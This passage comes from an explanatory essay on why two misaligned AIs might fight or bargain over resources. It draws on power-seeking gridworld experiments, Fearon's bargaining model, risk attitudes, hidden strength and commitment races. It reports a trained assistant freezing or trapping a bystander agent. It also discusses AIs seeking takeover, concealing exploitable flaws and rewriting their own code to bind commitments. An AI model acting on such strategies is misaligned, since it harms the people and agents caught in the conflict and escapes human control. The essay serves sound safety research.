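Harris and Suo next ran experiments in a 7×7 maze with 31 open cells, again with unrelated goals. This time they varied the discount factor, which sets how far ahead the agents look, and whether the agents could occupy the same cell. With a discount factor of 0.1, a reward two steps away keeps only 1% of its value, while with a factor of 0.99, a reward fifty steps away keeps about 60%. When the agents could not share a cell, one could stand in a corridor and block the other's path.

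| Correlation between the agents' POWER | Sharing a cell allowed | Sharing a cell forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The short-sighted agents' interests were less opposed when they could not overlap by occupying the same cell, because both lost options when they stood next to each other and so had a reason to keep their distance. One comparison kept H in the same place and put A either in the corridor cell beside it or at a junction further away. When the agents could overlap, H had more POWER with A in the corridor (0.680) than at the junction (0.653), because A had fewer moves in the corridor. When they could not overlap, A blocked one of H's moves by standing in the corridor, and H had more POWER with A at the junction (0.651) than in the corridor (0.640).

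With far-sighted agents, the same rule made things worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor at its upper right, and if A reaches the entrance while H is inside, A can keep H there. When H was in the corridor and A was two steps from being able to block the exit, H's POWER was low and A's was at its highest. These states account for much of the shift from −0.32 to −0.45. A has no goal of trapping H. Trapping H probably helps A because A's rewards depend on both agents' positions, and A has more freedom to choose which combinations occur when H is stuck.

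A short-sighted agent gains nothing from the blocking strategy, because the benefit comes later. As Harris and Suo raised the discount factor, signs of the strategy appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9, which surprised them. They reported this as an anecdote and did not publish the data. If the pattern is general, two AIs could look compatible while their plans are short and become much less compatible as their plans get longer.

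### What the gridworlds leave out

In these experiments, even agents with unrelated goals have rewards that depend on where the other one stands. When A moves, H's rewards for the cells around it change, so the agents could affect each other even when they could walk through one another. If each had cared only about its own position, neither could have affected the other on the open 3×3 grid. The goals of a paperclip AI and a diamond AI are somewhat different. The paperclip AI cares about the diamond AI only because of the electricity the diamond AI might use, and the grids contain nothing that an agent can use up.

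Freezing H matters even more, because two AIs of similar speed would both adapt. H might learn to stay out of the dead end, or to trap A there first. Harris and Suo froze H because, if both agents keep adapting, the calculation requires a Nash equilibrium, and a game can have several, with different values for each agent. Freezing H also suited their aim of modeling a slow human and a fast AI. They acknowledge that their definition is not very informative about evenly matched opponents, such as two good chess players. The definition may fit an older AI facing a much faster successor better than it fits the two equals we have been imagining, though applying the results to either pair is an extrapolation.

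Agent A also has complete information, since it trains against H's exact behaviour. Real rivals might misjudge each other's goals. One commenter asked whether two agents with identical goals might still arm themselves if neither could be sure of the other's goals, but the model cannot be used to answer this.

Finally, the agents cannot talk, trade or make promises. A might be willing to let H out of the corridor if H agreed to go where A wanted it, but neither can propose this. The correlations are all well short of −1, and both short-sighted agents preferred to keep apart, so they had some shared interests on which to base a deal. A negative correlation shows that two agents tend to want different positions, but not whether they would fight over them.

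Harris and Suo acknowledged that their work was preliminary. They described their conclusions as based on anecdotal examples, reported only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they had run, and noted that A's random behaviour during H's training affected the results fairly strongly. They also said it would be good news if the effect proved not to be robust.

More basically, reward functions may not represent an AI's goals. Turner later added a warning to the copy of the 2021 post on his website, calling it a misconception to treat them as goals. In his view, rewards shape an AI's behaviour during training, but the trained AI need not want the reward. If he is right, an average over reward functions is weaker evidence about the goals that trained AIs are likely to have.

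### Later measurements

Gladstone AI, the company where Harris and Suo did the work, released their code as a toolkit called POWERplay so that others could extend the experiments. There seems to have been little follow-up on the central question. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites POWERplay for the measurement of power-seeking among several agents, and treats power-seeking as "proven or measured" in the settings where that is currently possible. This is generous for the multi-agent case, since Harris and Suo reported so few settings.

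Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, defined one agent's power over another as how much it could reduce the other's reward by changing a single action. In one of their games, two players earn 3 each if both choose a productive but exposed action, but either could switch to an attack that leaves the other with nothing. A safer action guarantees 2. A player that trusts its partner and cares only about its expected reward takes the exposed action. If the player also subtracts a penalty for each unit of reward its partner could take away, the safer action becomes better once that penalty exceeds one third. Vulnerability can therefore count against an action even when nobody attacks. However, their experiments used only agents that shared a reward, because the aim was to make teams robust to a member's failure.

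The closest later test is *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025). It placed three simulated agents on 5×5 grids: a user, an AI assistant trained to help the user, and a bystander with its own goals. Instead of POWER, it used empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions influence the resulting state of the environment, regardless of the agent's goals. The assistant counts as disempowering the bystander if the bystander has less of this influence than it would have had alongside an assistant that moved at random.

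Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts and trained assistants with two objectives. One was to increase the user's empowerment, and the other was to infer the user's goal and help with it. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the objective and on what the assistant could do. Sometimes the assistant pushed a box towards the bystander's goal and then stopped on top of it. In another layout, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it would not have helped the user.

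The highest and lowest rates of disempowerment both come from the condition in which the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The assistant that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, and the one that increased the user's empowerment did so in 27%. The researchers suspect that the first assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze it to stop them. The second already accounted for a bystander that moved at random, so it had less reason to intervene. Greater ability did not reliably make things worse for the bystander, and the assistant's objective mattered a great deal.

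These percentages measure how often the bystander lost influence, not how much it lost. In most of the other conditions the rate was between 43% and 61%, so in about half of the layouts the bystander did no worse than with a random assistant. The bystander also followed a fixed rule and never learned to respond, the same simplification Harris and Suo made with Agent H. Still, the result counts against reading Turner's conjecture as a law, because the bystander lost influence much more often under some objectives than others, even on the same board with the same opportunities to get in its way.

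In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected significantly less reward as a result. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a measure of human power for AI systems to increase. Both approaches depend on a designer who can choose the AI's objective. Two misaligned AIs would give weight to each other's power only if they had something to gain by it.

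## Why rivals may divide resources instead of fighting

Two advanced AIs could probably negotiate, unlike the agents in the gridworld experiments, so a fight between them is harder to explain. Political scientists have the same difficulty explaining wars between states.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why two sides fight when both know beforehand that fighting will bring losses. They could agree at the start on whatever outcome the war would decide, and keep everything the fighting would destroy.

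Rivals may do better by dividing resources than by fighting, even when one of them expects to gain from a fight. Suppose two AIs, A and B, share a data centre with 100 units of computing power, of which A has 30 and B has 70. If they fight, A expects to end up with 50 units after its losses, and B expects to end up with 30. If B instead hands over 25 units, A has 55 and B has 45, which is more than either expected from fighting. People often explain fighting by saying that each side expects to gain more than it loses. Here, the prospect of gain explains why A is dissatisfied with 30 units, but it doesn't explain why the two would fight when they could make this deal.

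Fearon's model gives the conditions under which such a deal exists.

### Deriving the bargaining range

The bargaining range is the set of divisions that every party prefers to fighting. In Fearon's model, A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes all of it. Whoever wins, A loses c_A by fighting and B loses c_B. We assume for now that each side cares only about how much it gets on average.

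1. A can expect p − c_A from fighting, so it prefers any settlement that gives it a larger share than this.
2. B can expect 1 − p − c_B from fighting.
3. If a settlement gives A the share x, B gets 1 − x. This is better for B than fighting as long as x is less than p + c_B.
4. Both sides therefore prefer a settlement whenever x is between p − c_A and p + c_B.

The width of the range is c_A + c_B, the total cost of fighting. However small that cost is, some division is better for both sides than fighting.

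In the data centre, suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a fight, and each AI would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting, whichever one wins. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 units from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 units is better for both than a fight. If they split the units 60–40, each is 10 units better off than it would be on average after fighting.

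The model doesn't guarantee a fair division. If A's chance of winning were 90%, the range would run from 80 to 100, and B might have to settle for almost nothing. Bargaining skill and the order of offers also matter. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) considered a version in which one side makes a single offer. If B makes the offer and knows exactly how strong A is, it offers A just enough to prevent a fight. With the original odds, that is 50 units, so B keeps the other 50, including everything the two save by not fighting. Powell pointed out that in this model B would rather concede than fight, no matter how much it had to give up.

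The model includes only the costs that the parties themselves care about. Fearon deliberately set aside wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer. Misaligned AIs could be in a similar position if their fight mostly destroyed things that people value. If the fight over the data centre did the same total damage, but 16 of the 20 units of cost fell on people and only two on each AI, the range would shrink to between 58 and 62.

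Peace can also use up resources. Powell noted that states may prefer fighting if guarding against an attack indefinitely would take more resources than trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose A and B must each keep 12 units permanently on guard, and that a fight would end this need. Peace then leaves only 76 units for them to use. A still wants at least 50 and B at least 30, a total of 80, so no division satisfies both. A settlement would be worthwhile only if they found a way to feel safe that used fewer units.

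### How attitudes to risk change the range

So far A has been risk-neutral, meaning it values a 60% chance of all 100 units as much as 60 units for certain. A risk-averse AI would accept fewer than 60 to avoid the gamble, and a risk-seeking one would demand more.

An AI is risk-averse about resources if each extra unit is worth less to it than the one before. Suppose the utility of a share is its square root, so that a quarter of the computing power is worth half as much as all of it, and suppose that fighting uses up and destroys nothing. A's 60% chance of winning gives it an expected utility of 0.6, the same as being guaranteed 36 of the 100 units, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. B's 40% chance is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 16 units. Risk aversion alone therefore makes any split that gives A between 36 and 84 units better for both than fighting.

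Fearon proved that this holds generally. If neither side is risk-seeking, dividing the resources in proportion to each side's chance of winning is at least as good for each side as fighting for all of them. If fighting would also harm both sides or use up their resources, both do strictly better by dividing.

Risk aversion makes an AI easier to satisfy, but it can also make it easier to exploit. If A has square-root utility and B is risk-neutral, then without war costs both would accept any split that gives A between 36 and 60 units. The splits added by A's risk aversion all give A less than the 60 units it could win on average by fighting.

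If both AIs are risk-seeking and the utility of a share is its square, half the computing power is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. Without losses from fighting, A would need about 77 units to give up its chance of winning and B would need about 63, which together exceed the total available. Even if fighting reduced each one's expected utility by a tenth of the value of total victory, they would still need about 71 and 55 units, so no fixed split would satisfy both.

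A milder taste for risk need not rule out a settlement. Florida State University's *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a set of lecture notes, describes two nations with a 40% and a 60% chance of winning, each of which would lose a fifth of the value of total victory by fighting. The utility of a share is the share raised to some power, and the range depends on that power:

| Power | Attitude to risk | Shares for the weaker nation that both prefer to war |
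|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Risk-averse | 4% to 84% |
| 1 | Risk-neutral | 20% to 60% |
| 3/2 | Mildly risk-seeking | 34% to 46% |
| 2 | Strongly risk-seeking | None |

Even strongly risk-seeking parties have an alternative to fighting. Powell observed that a war is a lottery in which both sides also suffer losses, so a lottery with the same odds and no losses must be better for everyone. If A and B draw lots for the data centre and A has a 60% chance of winning, A's expected utility is 0.6, compared with 0.5 from a fight in which it loses the equivalent of a tenth of the prize's value. B gets 0.4 instead of 0.3. Both prefer any lottery that gives A between a 50% and a 70% chance, which is the original bargaining range expressed as odds.

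### Would AIs be risk-averse?

Salamon and Shulman, in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, argued that many AIs would be risk-averse about resources. In their example, an AI wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach the maximum, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of getting everything. It prefers the gamble if reaching the maximum would take the whole universe.

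If the maximum is far higher still, the AI may care most about the tiny chance that unknown physics would provide vastly more resources. It would then mainly need enough resources to run good experiments, and it may become fairly risk-averse again because doubling its share of the universe would not double its chance of a discovery. This last case is speculative, since it requires an AI to base its choices entirely on extremely unlikely possibilities. Shulman's abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, nevertheless concluded that most goals would make an AI risk-averse about resources, with a narrow class of exceptions. The paperclip AI could be one of them, because twice the resources might mean twice the paperclips.

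An AI's attitude to risk has a large effect on what it takes to keep the peace. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it is risk-neutral about resources, it will want more than half the universe in return for not trying. If its utility from a wealth of w dollars is instead 1 − e^(−0.01w), a function that levels off quickly, it would give up its chance at the universe for a 51% chance of being paid about $394. The paper is about deals between humans and AIs, but the arithmetic would be the same if the offer came from another AI. The AI must think payment more likely than victory, so one that was almost sure to win would still fight.

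Experiments suggest that current models are close to risk-neutral. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a certain number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. An agent with square-root utility would switch to the certain amount at 5 tokens, and one with squared utility at about 14. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6 tokens and its later GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. They suspect that newer models increasingly just calculate the average payoff. If AIs bargained this way, the room for a settlement would depend entirely on how much a fight would use up or destroy.

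Larger stakes made some models more cautious. As the average payoff of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, Claude Sonnet 5 went from accepting a guaranteed payment about 10% below that average to accepting one about 24% below it. For GPT-5.6, the discount rose from roughly zero to 8%. The researchers also tied the tokens to consequences such as how many extra graphics processors an AI would get. Of the 20 statistically reliable changes in behaviour, 18 were towards the guaranteed amount, though GPT-5.6 did not respond to the consequences. These were hypothetical bets with even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that the answers may not predict what a model does when it acts as an agent. They are even weaker evidence about a future misaligned AI.

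Developers may be able to influence these attitudes. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, 2026) wrote a constitution describing an agent that is risk-averse about resources and trained four models to follow it. The models never saw the test's question format during training, but they were competitive with models trained directly on it, and two of the four generalised better to unfamiliar cases. It is unknown whether such training would still work when an AI had a real chance of seizing power, because nobody can safely train on that situation.

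### Indivisible prizes

Fearon's basic result also assumes that the parties can divide the prize as finely as they like. Two AIs can split computing power this way, but they may not be able to split sole control of the future. If each insists on having sole control, no compromise seems possible.

Most goals do not require sole control, however. The paperclip AI wants control so that it can make paperclips, and it could still make a great many with half the universe's resources. Dividing resources is harder with an AI that wants no diamonds to exist anywhere. A diamond-free region is worthless to it if diamonds exist elsewhere, so a larger share doesn't help until it has everything.

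Fearon thought truly indivisible disputes were rare, for three reasons. Most disputes involve several issues, so one side can concede one issue in return for another. The sides can also pay each other, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. And if only two outcomes are possible, they can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among their families.

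He acknowledged that such solutions are often unworkable in practice. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Having the candidates alternate probably occurred to nobody, and it would have violated too many conventions. AIs might be bound by fewer conventions. For instance, if they could not share control of a data centre's security system, one could take the system and compensate the other with extra chips.

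Other political scientists give indivisibility more weight. Powell cites Hassner's view that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and Goddard's view that a territory can come to seem indivisible because of how the parties justify their claims to it. Powell replied that even when something can't be divided, both sides are better off holding a lottery for it, with the same odds of winning as in a war, than fighting the war. He compared this to a contract dispute in which both parties prefer binding arbitration to an expensive trial, provided that each has about the same chance of winning either way.

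Arbitration is useful only if it is binding. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), gives the example of two countries that draw lots for a holy site. After the draw, the loser has no reason to give up the site unless something holds it to the agreement. The problem is especially serious when the prize is sole control of the future, because the loser would have to stand by while the winner became powerful enough to break any other promise, including a promise of compensation. Powell therefore classed indivisibility as a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one party could not be relied on to keep it. Two AIs may both prefer a lottery to fighting and still be unable to use one.

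### What could still cause a fight

Clifton's post belongs to a series he wrote with Martin and DiGiovanni at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict involving advanced AI. It asks why rational agents would end up with an outcome when they all prefer some other possible outcome. "Rational" here means that an agent maximises its expected utility, given what it believes. The post lists six possible causes:

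- An agent has private information about its strength or its willingness to fight, and cannot or will not reveal it.
- The agents cannot commit themselves to keeping a peaceful agreement.
- The prize is indivisible, and the agents have no way to draw lots for it.
- The agents settle into a stable pattern that is worse for all of them than another one. For example, two AIs might each devote half their chips to defence because the other does.
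- The agents misjudge what the others will do. They might, for instance, commit themselves to clashing demands because each expects the other to give way.
- An agent refuses to cooperate because it fears a rival that punishes agents willing to cooperate but leaves the stubborn ones alone.

Clifton thinks that the last cause is implausible and that capable agents are unlikely to settle into a pattern they can all see is worse. Powell also doubted that bad but stable patterns could explain wars, unless a theory could explain why states would end up in one.

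The argument that the list is complete is informal. Game theorists have shown that a peaceful outcome can be stable among agents that know everything relevant about one another, can make promises that depend on the others' promises, and can draw lots together. The outcome only has to give each agent more than it could guarantee itself alone. Agents therefore fight only if one of these conditions fails or if they miss a peaceful outcome that is available. Clifton allows for a few implausible exceptions.

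The list leaves out mistakes because it covers only rational agents. An AI might miscalculate its chances, overlook a possible deal or pursue a task recklessly. Fearon likewise did not claim that real wars are always rational. He thought a clear account of the rational case would make it easier to see how much irrationality matters. For AIs, how much it matters may depend on timing, since early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they are good at avoiding one.

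### Spite and other conflict-prone preferences

All six causes assume that some outcome would be better for everyone than fighting. This may be false if an agent wants conflict for its own sake or wants its rival to suffer. Clifton gives two extreme examples. A purely spiteful agent tries only to make another agent's outcome as bad as possible. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement.

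He thinks such extremes are unlikely, but weaker versions can still shrink the bargaining range. In the data centre, suppose both AIs are risk-neutral and each counts every unit the other holds as half a unit of loss to itself. Each AI's losses from fighting are now partly offset by the other's losses, so the range shrinks from 50–70 to about 57–63.

If each AI dislikes the other having a unit as much as it values having one itself, the range of divisions that both prefer to fighting disappears. A fight leaves A with 50 units and B with 30 on average, which puts A ahead by 20. A 60–40 split gives A the same lead, so A will settle only if it gets more than 60 units, and B will settle only if A gets fewer than 60. A lottery cannot help, because the two AIs care only about the difference between their holdings.

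*"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, an essay on game theory, proposes the term "completely adversarial" for situations where no possible outcome is better for everyone than another. It warns against confusing these with disputes over a fixed stock of resources. Two AIs dividing exactly 100 units can still both want to avoid damaging the data centre, or both prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble.

Spite could arise from training. Clifton suggests that if developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent may benefit from giving up some of its own score to reduce an opponent's score by more. Biologists and game theorists have described similar pressures in evolution. An AI might also learn from human behaviour that is more aggressive than people would endorse on reflection. These are reasons to examine competitive training carefully, but the argument is by analogy and does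 not show that training has produced spiteful AIs.

Convergent goals explain why the paperclip AI and the diamond AI have a dispute, but instrumental convergence does not predict spite. To explain a fight, we also need one of Clifton's six causes, a mistake, a conflict-prone preference, or a peace that would take too many resources to guard.

Strong demand for resources can make these other problems more dangerous. If A and B disputed 1,000 units and a fight still cost each of them only 10, the range would run from 590 to 610. A settlement would still be better for both, but an error of 2% in estimating A's chance of winning would be enough to put an offer outside the range.

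## Conflict caused by hidden strength or clashing demands

When A and B both knew that A had a 60% chance of winning the data centre, they could find a division that both preferred to fighting. Suppose instead that B knows how strong it is and A does not. A then has to guess what B will accept, and may rationally make an offer that risks war.

### An offer that risks war

The data centre still has 100 units of computing power, and each AI would still lose 10 units by fighting, whether or not it won. B has a 30% chance of winning if it is weak and a 70% chance if it is strong. B knows which is true, but A thinks the two are equally likely. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

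A weak B can expect 30 − 10 = 20 units from fighting, and a strong B can expect 70 − 10 = 60. If B accepts any offer at least as good as fighting, only two offers make sense for A:

| A offers B | If B is weak | If B is strong | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 units | B accepts, and A keeps 40 | B accepts, and A keeps 40 | 40 |
| 20 units | B accepts, and A keeps 80 | B fights, and A expects 30 − 10 = 20 | 50 |

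A does better on average by offering 20 units, so it takes the gamble, and war follows half the time. If A had known B's strength, it would have offered 20 units to a weak B and 60 to a strong one. They would never have fought, and A would have averaged 60 units instead of 50.

Whether war follows A's offer depends on a fact A cannot observe, so A makes the same offer in either case. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, compared explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin landed heads.

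A would do better to offer enough to satisfy a strong B, rather than gamble, if each AI's losses from a fight exceeded 20 units or if A thought B was more than two-thirds likely to be strong. Fearon proved more generally that when A is unsure what B will tolerate and A's own losses from war would not be too large, A's best demand usually carries some risk of war.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon showed that they can also begin when both sides agree about it. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units and both know that each has a 50% chance of winning a fight, but A doesn't know whether the harm from fighting would be as bad for B as losing 10 units or 40. Offering B 40 units would prevent a fight in either case and leave A with 60. Offering 10 would satisfy B only if it minds the harm more, but A would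 average 65, so A risks the fight. It could be similarly hard to tell how much an AI with unfamiliar goals minds losses.

### Why a strong AI cannot simply say so

If A offered 60 units to any B that claimed to be strong, a weak B would make the same claim and gain 40 units. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the claim. Fearon showed that if B loses nothing by making an announcement, A makes the same demand whatever B announces (unless A picks its demands at random), and the announcement doesn't change the risk of war.

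His historical example is July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not accept military action against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

B could support its claim with an action that a weak B would not want to copy, such as preparing an attack in a way that might set off a war. But the risk of war may have to be very high for this to work. Suppose A would offer 25 units to a B it knew was weak and 65 to one it knew was strong. A weak B that bluffed would get 65 units if war did not break out and could expect 20 if it did. Bluffing would beat the honest 25 units unless the risk of war was above about 89%, so a less risky display would not convince A. Other signals may be safer, but Fearon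 notes that costly signals do not generally remove the risk of war and can increase it.

With more than two parties, an AI might also fight to build a reputation. Fearon suggests that a small state may fight a losing war against a larger one to show that it is hard to subjugate. An AI with several rivals could have the same reason to fight over a data centre, even if the fight would do more damage than the data centre was worth.

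### When revealing a strength destroys it

B might let A inspect the evidence instead of asking A to trust it. If inspection had no side effects, this would often reveal B's strength, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose B's chance of winning could be 30%, 50% or 70%. If it were 70%, B would prove it to get a better offer. If B stayed silent, A would therefore infer that B's chance was at most 50%, so B would also prove a 50% chance. B would stay silent only if its chance were 30%, and A could infer this from its silence.

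Now suppose B is strong because it has found a flaw, unknown to A, in the software that protects A's computers. If B shows A the flaw, A can repair it, and B's chance of winning falls from 70% to 30%. B could then expect only 20 units from fighting instead of 60, so it keeps the flaw secret. A offers 20 units, and they fight. If B's strength came from having more chips, A could count them without reducing B's chance of winning.

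Japan had a similar problem in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had based its plans on much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region. As Fearon points out, Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not reveal its plans without making victory less likely.

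### Conditional disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, studied agents that reveal private information only to others that have committed to using it in a particular way. In our example, A would first commit to dividing the data centre as if it could never repair the flaw. B could then show A the flaw, and they might agree on 65 units for B and 35 for A. A could repair the flaw afterwards without changing the settlement.

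The scheme works like this:

1. Each AI adopts a rule for what it will reveal and how it will act, depending on the rules the others have adopted.
2. If all the rules fit together, the AIs reveal their information to one another and carry out the settlement.
3. If one AI adopts some other rule, the rest tell it nothing and act to keep its payoff as low as they can.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such rules can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each AI at least what it could expect if the others punished it. Ordinary disclosure has no such guarantee. In their example, a country has a strong army but a weak point in one of two places. An enemy that had to guess the place would not risk a sneak attack, but inspectors sent to assess the army would also find the weak point. The country therefore refuses inspection, even if this means war.

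The scheme requires B to prove that its information is genuine, and A's promise must still bind A once it knows the secret. AIs from different developers must also be able to understand each other's rules, and B must be able to show its rule without revealing the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the AIs could inspect each other inside a secure box that erases its contents if a copy tries to pass on forbidden information. They also wrote a program that follows the scheme. It occasionally cooperates without checking, to avoid an endless loop in which each program waits to see what the other will do, but this leaves it slightly open to exploitation. They acknowledged that neither human institutions nor AI systems of the time had the transparency and ability to commit that the scheme needs.

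### Would AIs know each other's strength better than states do?

Two AIs could probably count each other's power stations and data centres about as well as states count tanks. Skill at finding software flaws or manipulating people is harder to see from outside, and it could change with every new version of an AI. An AI may also lose this kind of strength by demonstrating it.

Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that failures of information are especially likely between AIs and humans, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and AIs and humans analyse information differently. An AI would also have trouble measuring another AI's capabilities and interpreting its workings, but two AIs with similar training might analyse the same evidence in similar ways.

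One AI might be able to inspect a copy of another, an advantage that states lack. Clifton gives reasons not to rely on this. An AI might first have to design a more transparent successor, and its rivals could gain a decisive lead if that took a long time. Inspection may also have basic limits. If a very complex system's willingness to fight depended on a huge number of details, a rival might be able to learn it only by running simulations that require a lot of computation.

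Early AIs would probably know less about each other's strength than states do, especially if they expected to fight mainly by attacking each other's software. Later AIs could know far more than states if they found reliable ways to prove facts about themselves.

### Clashing commitments

AIs that know each other's exact strength can still fight if each commits to a demand before learning the other's. In the original data centre example, both know that A has a 60% chance of winning, and both would accept any split that gives A between 50 and 70 units. Suppose each AI can bind itself to a minimum share. A chooses between 55 and 65 units, B chooses between 35 and 45, and they split anything left over equally.

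| | B demands 35 | B demands 45 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 55 | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets 55, B gets 45 |
| A demands 65 | A gets 65, B gets 35 | They fight: A expects 50, B expects 30 |

Each AI does better on average with the higher demand if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to do the same. Suppose each puts that chance at 40%. A expects 59 units from the higher demand and 58 from the lower one, while B expects 39 and 38. Both make the higher demand, and they fight because the demands add up to 110 units. Each risked a war for an average gain of one unit, and since the outcome of a fight is uncertain, a risk-averse AI could easily prefer the lower demand.

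The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described why agents might rush into such commitments (Kokotajlo 2019, *The Commitment Races problem*). If A has already committed to demanding 65 units, B can do no better than accept 35. Both AIs therefore want to commit first, like drivers in a game of Chicken who try to win by throwing out the steering wheel. If both do this before seeing what the other has done, they crash. An agent gains by committing before it learns of the other's commitments, even if the other committed earlier, so it has a reason to commit while it still knows very little.

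AIs that are committed to fairness can still go to war if they define fairness differently. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Game theorists consider both standards reasonable. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

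Suppose A could use all 100 units, B could use only 50, and neither would get anything without a deal. The Nash solution is 50 units each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, so that each gets two-thirds of what it could use. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they demand a total of 117 units, and each sees the other as unfairly demanding too much.

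One objection is that a capable AI would see the danger and wait. Kokotajlo replies that AIs as a group would be better off if they all waited, but each gains by committing sooner, so an AI might commit before it was wise enough to choose well. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that an AI could make an unbreakable commitment by changing its own code, and that some AIs might be so hard to retaliate against that they would have little reason to worry about their reputation. Kokotajlo argues from hypothetical cases and was not certain that the problem is big.

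Better ways of making commitments would not remove the danger. An AI might promise to demand 60% unless its rival had already made an incompatible demand. But DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, points out that a rival that knew this could demand more and wait for the AI to back down, which gives the AI a reason to make its demand unconditional. Clifton adds that making commitments more credible could encourage agents to make more threats, and so increase the losses from conflict.

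Even AIs that can read each other's programs can end up in conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants that must agree on one of three times for a meeting. One time is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and the last is worth 1 to each. If the assistants do not agree, both users get 0. The assistants can read each other's code, but each user chooses a program before seeing the other's choice. If each user expects the other's program to give in to one that always insists on its user's preferred time, both will submit programs that insist, and there will be no meeting.

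A commenter on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* expected smart agents to avoid this trouble by adopting policies that make threats unprofitable. DiGiovanni replied that a rival might already have committed to a threat, believing that the agent would follow some other policy.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Rivals that cannot rule out a clash may still be able to make it less destructive. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for "safe Pareto improvements", changes that would leave every party at least as well off, however the parties would otherwise have bargained.

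In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each lets a representative decide whether to send an army to claim it, without knowing what the representative will do. If both send armies, they fight a war that is worth −3 to each. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

The countries can instead tell their representatives not to raise armies and to send only a leader if they want to claim the desert. If both leaders claim it, there is no war and each country gets 1, but the countries tell their representatives to treat this outcome as if it were worth −3. The representatives then face the same choice and scores as before, so they should make the same demands, but a clash now does no harm. Each country gives these instructions only if the other does too, since a country without an army would be easy to invade.

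The instruction to treat a harmless clash as a war is essential. Suppose that, without this instruction, A and B agreed to settle any clash over the data centre with a lottery that A had a 60% chance of winning. A clash would then be worth 60 units to A and 40 to B on average, instead of 50 and 30. Each AI would do better by making the higher demand whatever the other did, so their demands would always clash, and both AIs might demand even more. A would therefore want proof that B was demanding no more than it would have if a clash still meant war.

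DiGiovanni gives two other reasons an AI might refuse. Rivals that reject the arrangement might demand more from an AI that is known to accept it, and AIs might insist on different arrangements, which would recreate the original problem. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé showed that programs can sometimes avoid these difficulties by renegotiating. Such a program keeps its original demand, but if that clashes with the other program's demand, it accepts a better outcome that both propose. If nobody expects others to punish a willingness to renegotiate, each player does at least as well by using such a program.

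With further assumptions, each player is also willing to accept a guarantee of at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. In the meeting example, the guarantee gives each user at least 1 instead of 0. It would not help in the data centre example, because one efficient outcome gives A everything and B nothing, and B could expect more than that from fighting. The guarantee is most useful when a fight would be worse for both sides than giving in.

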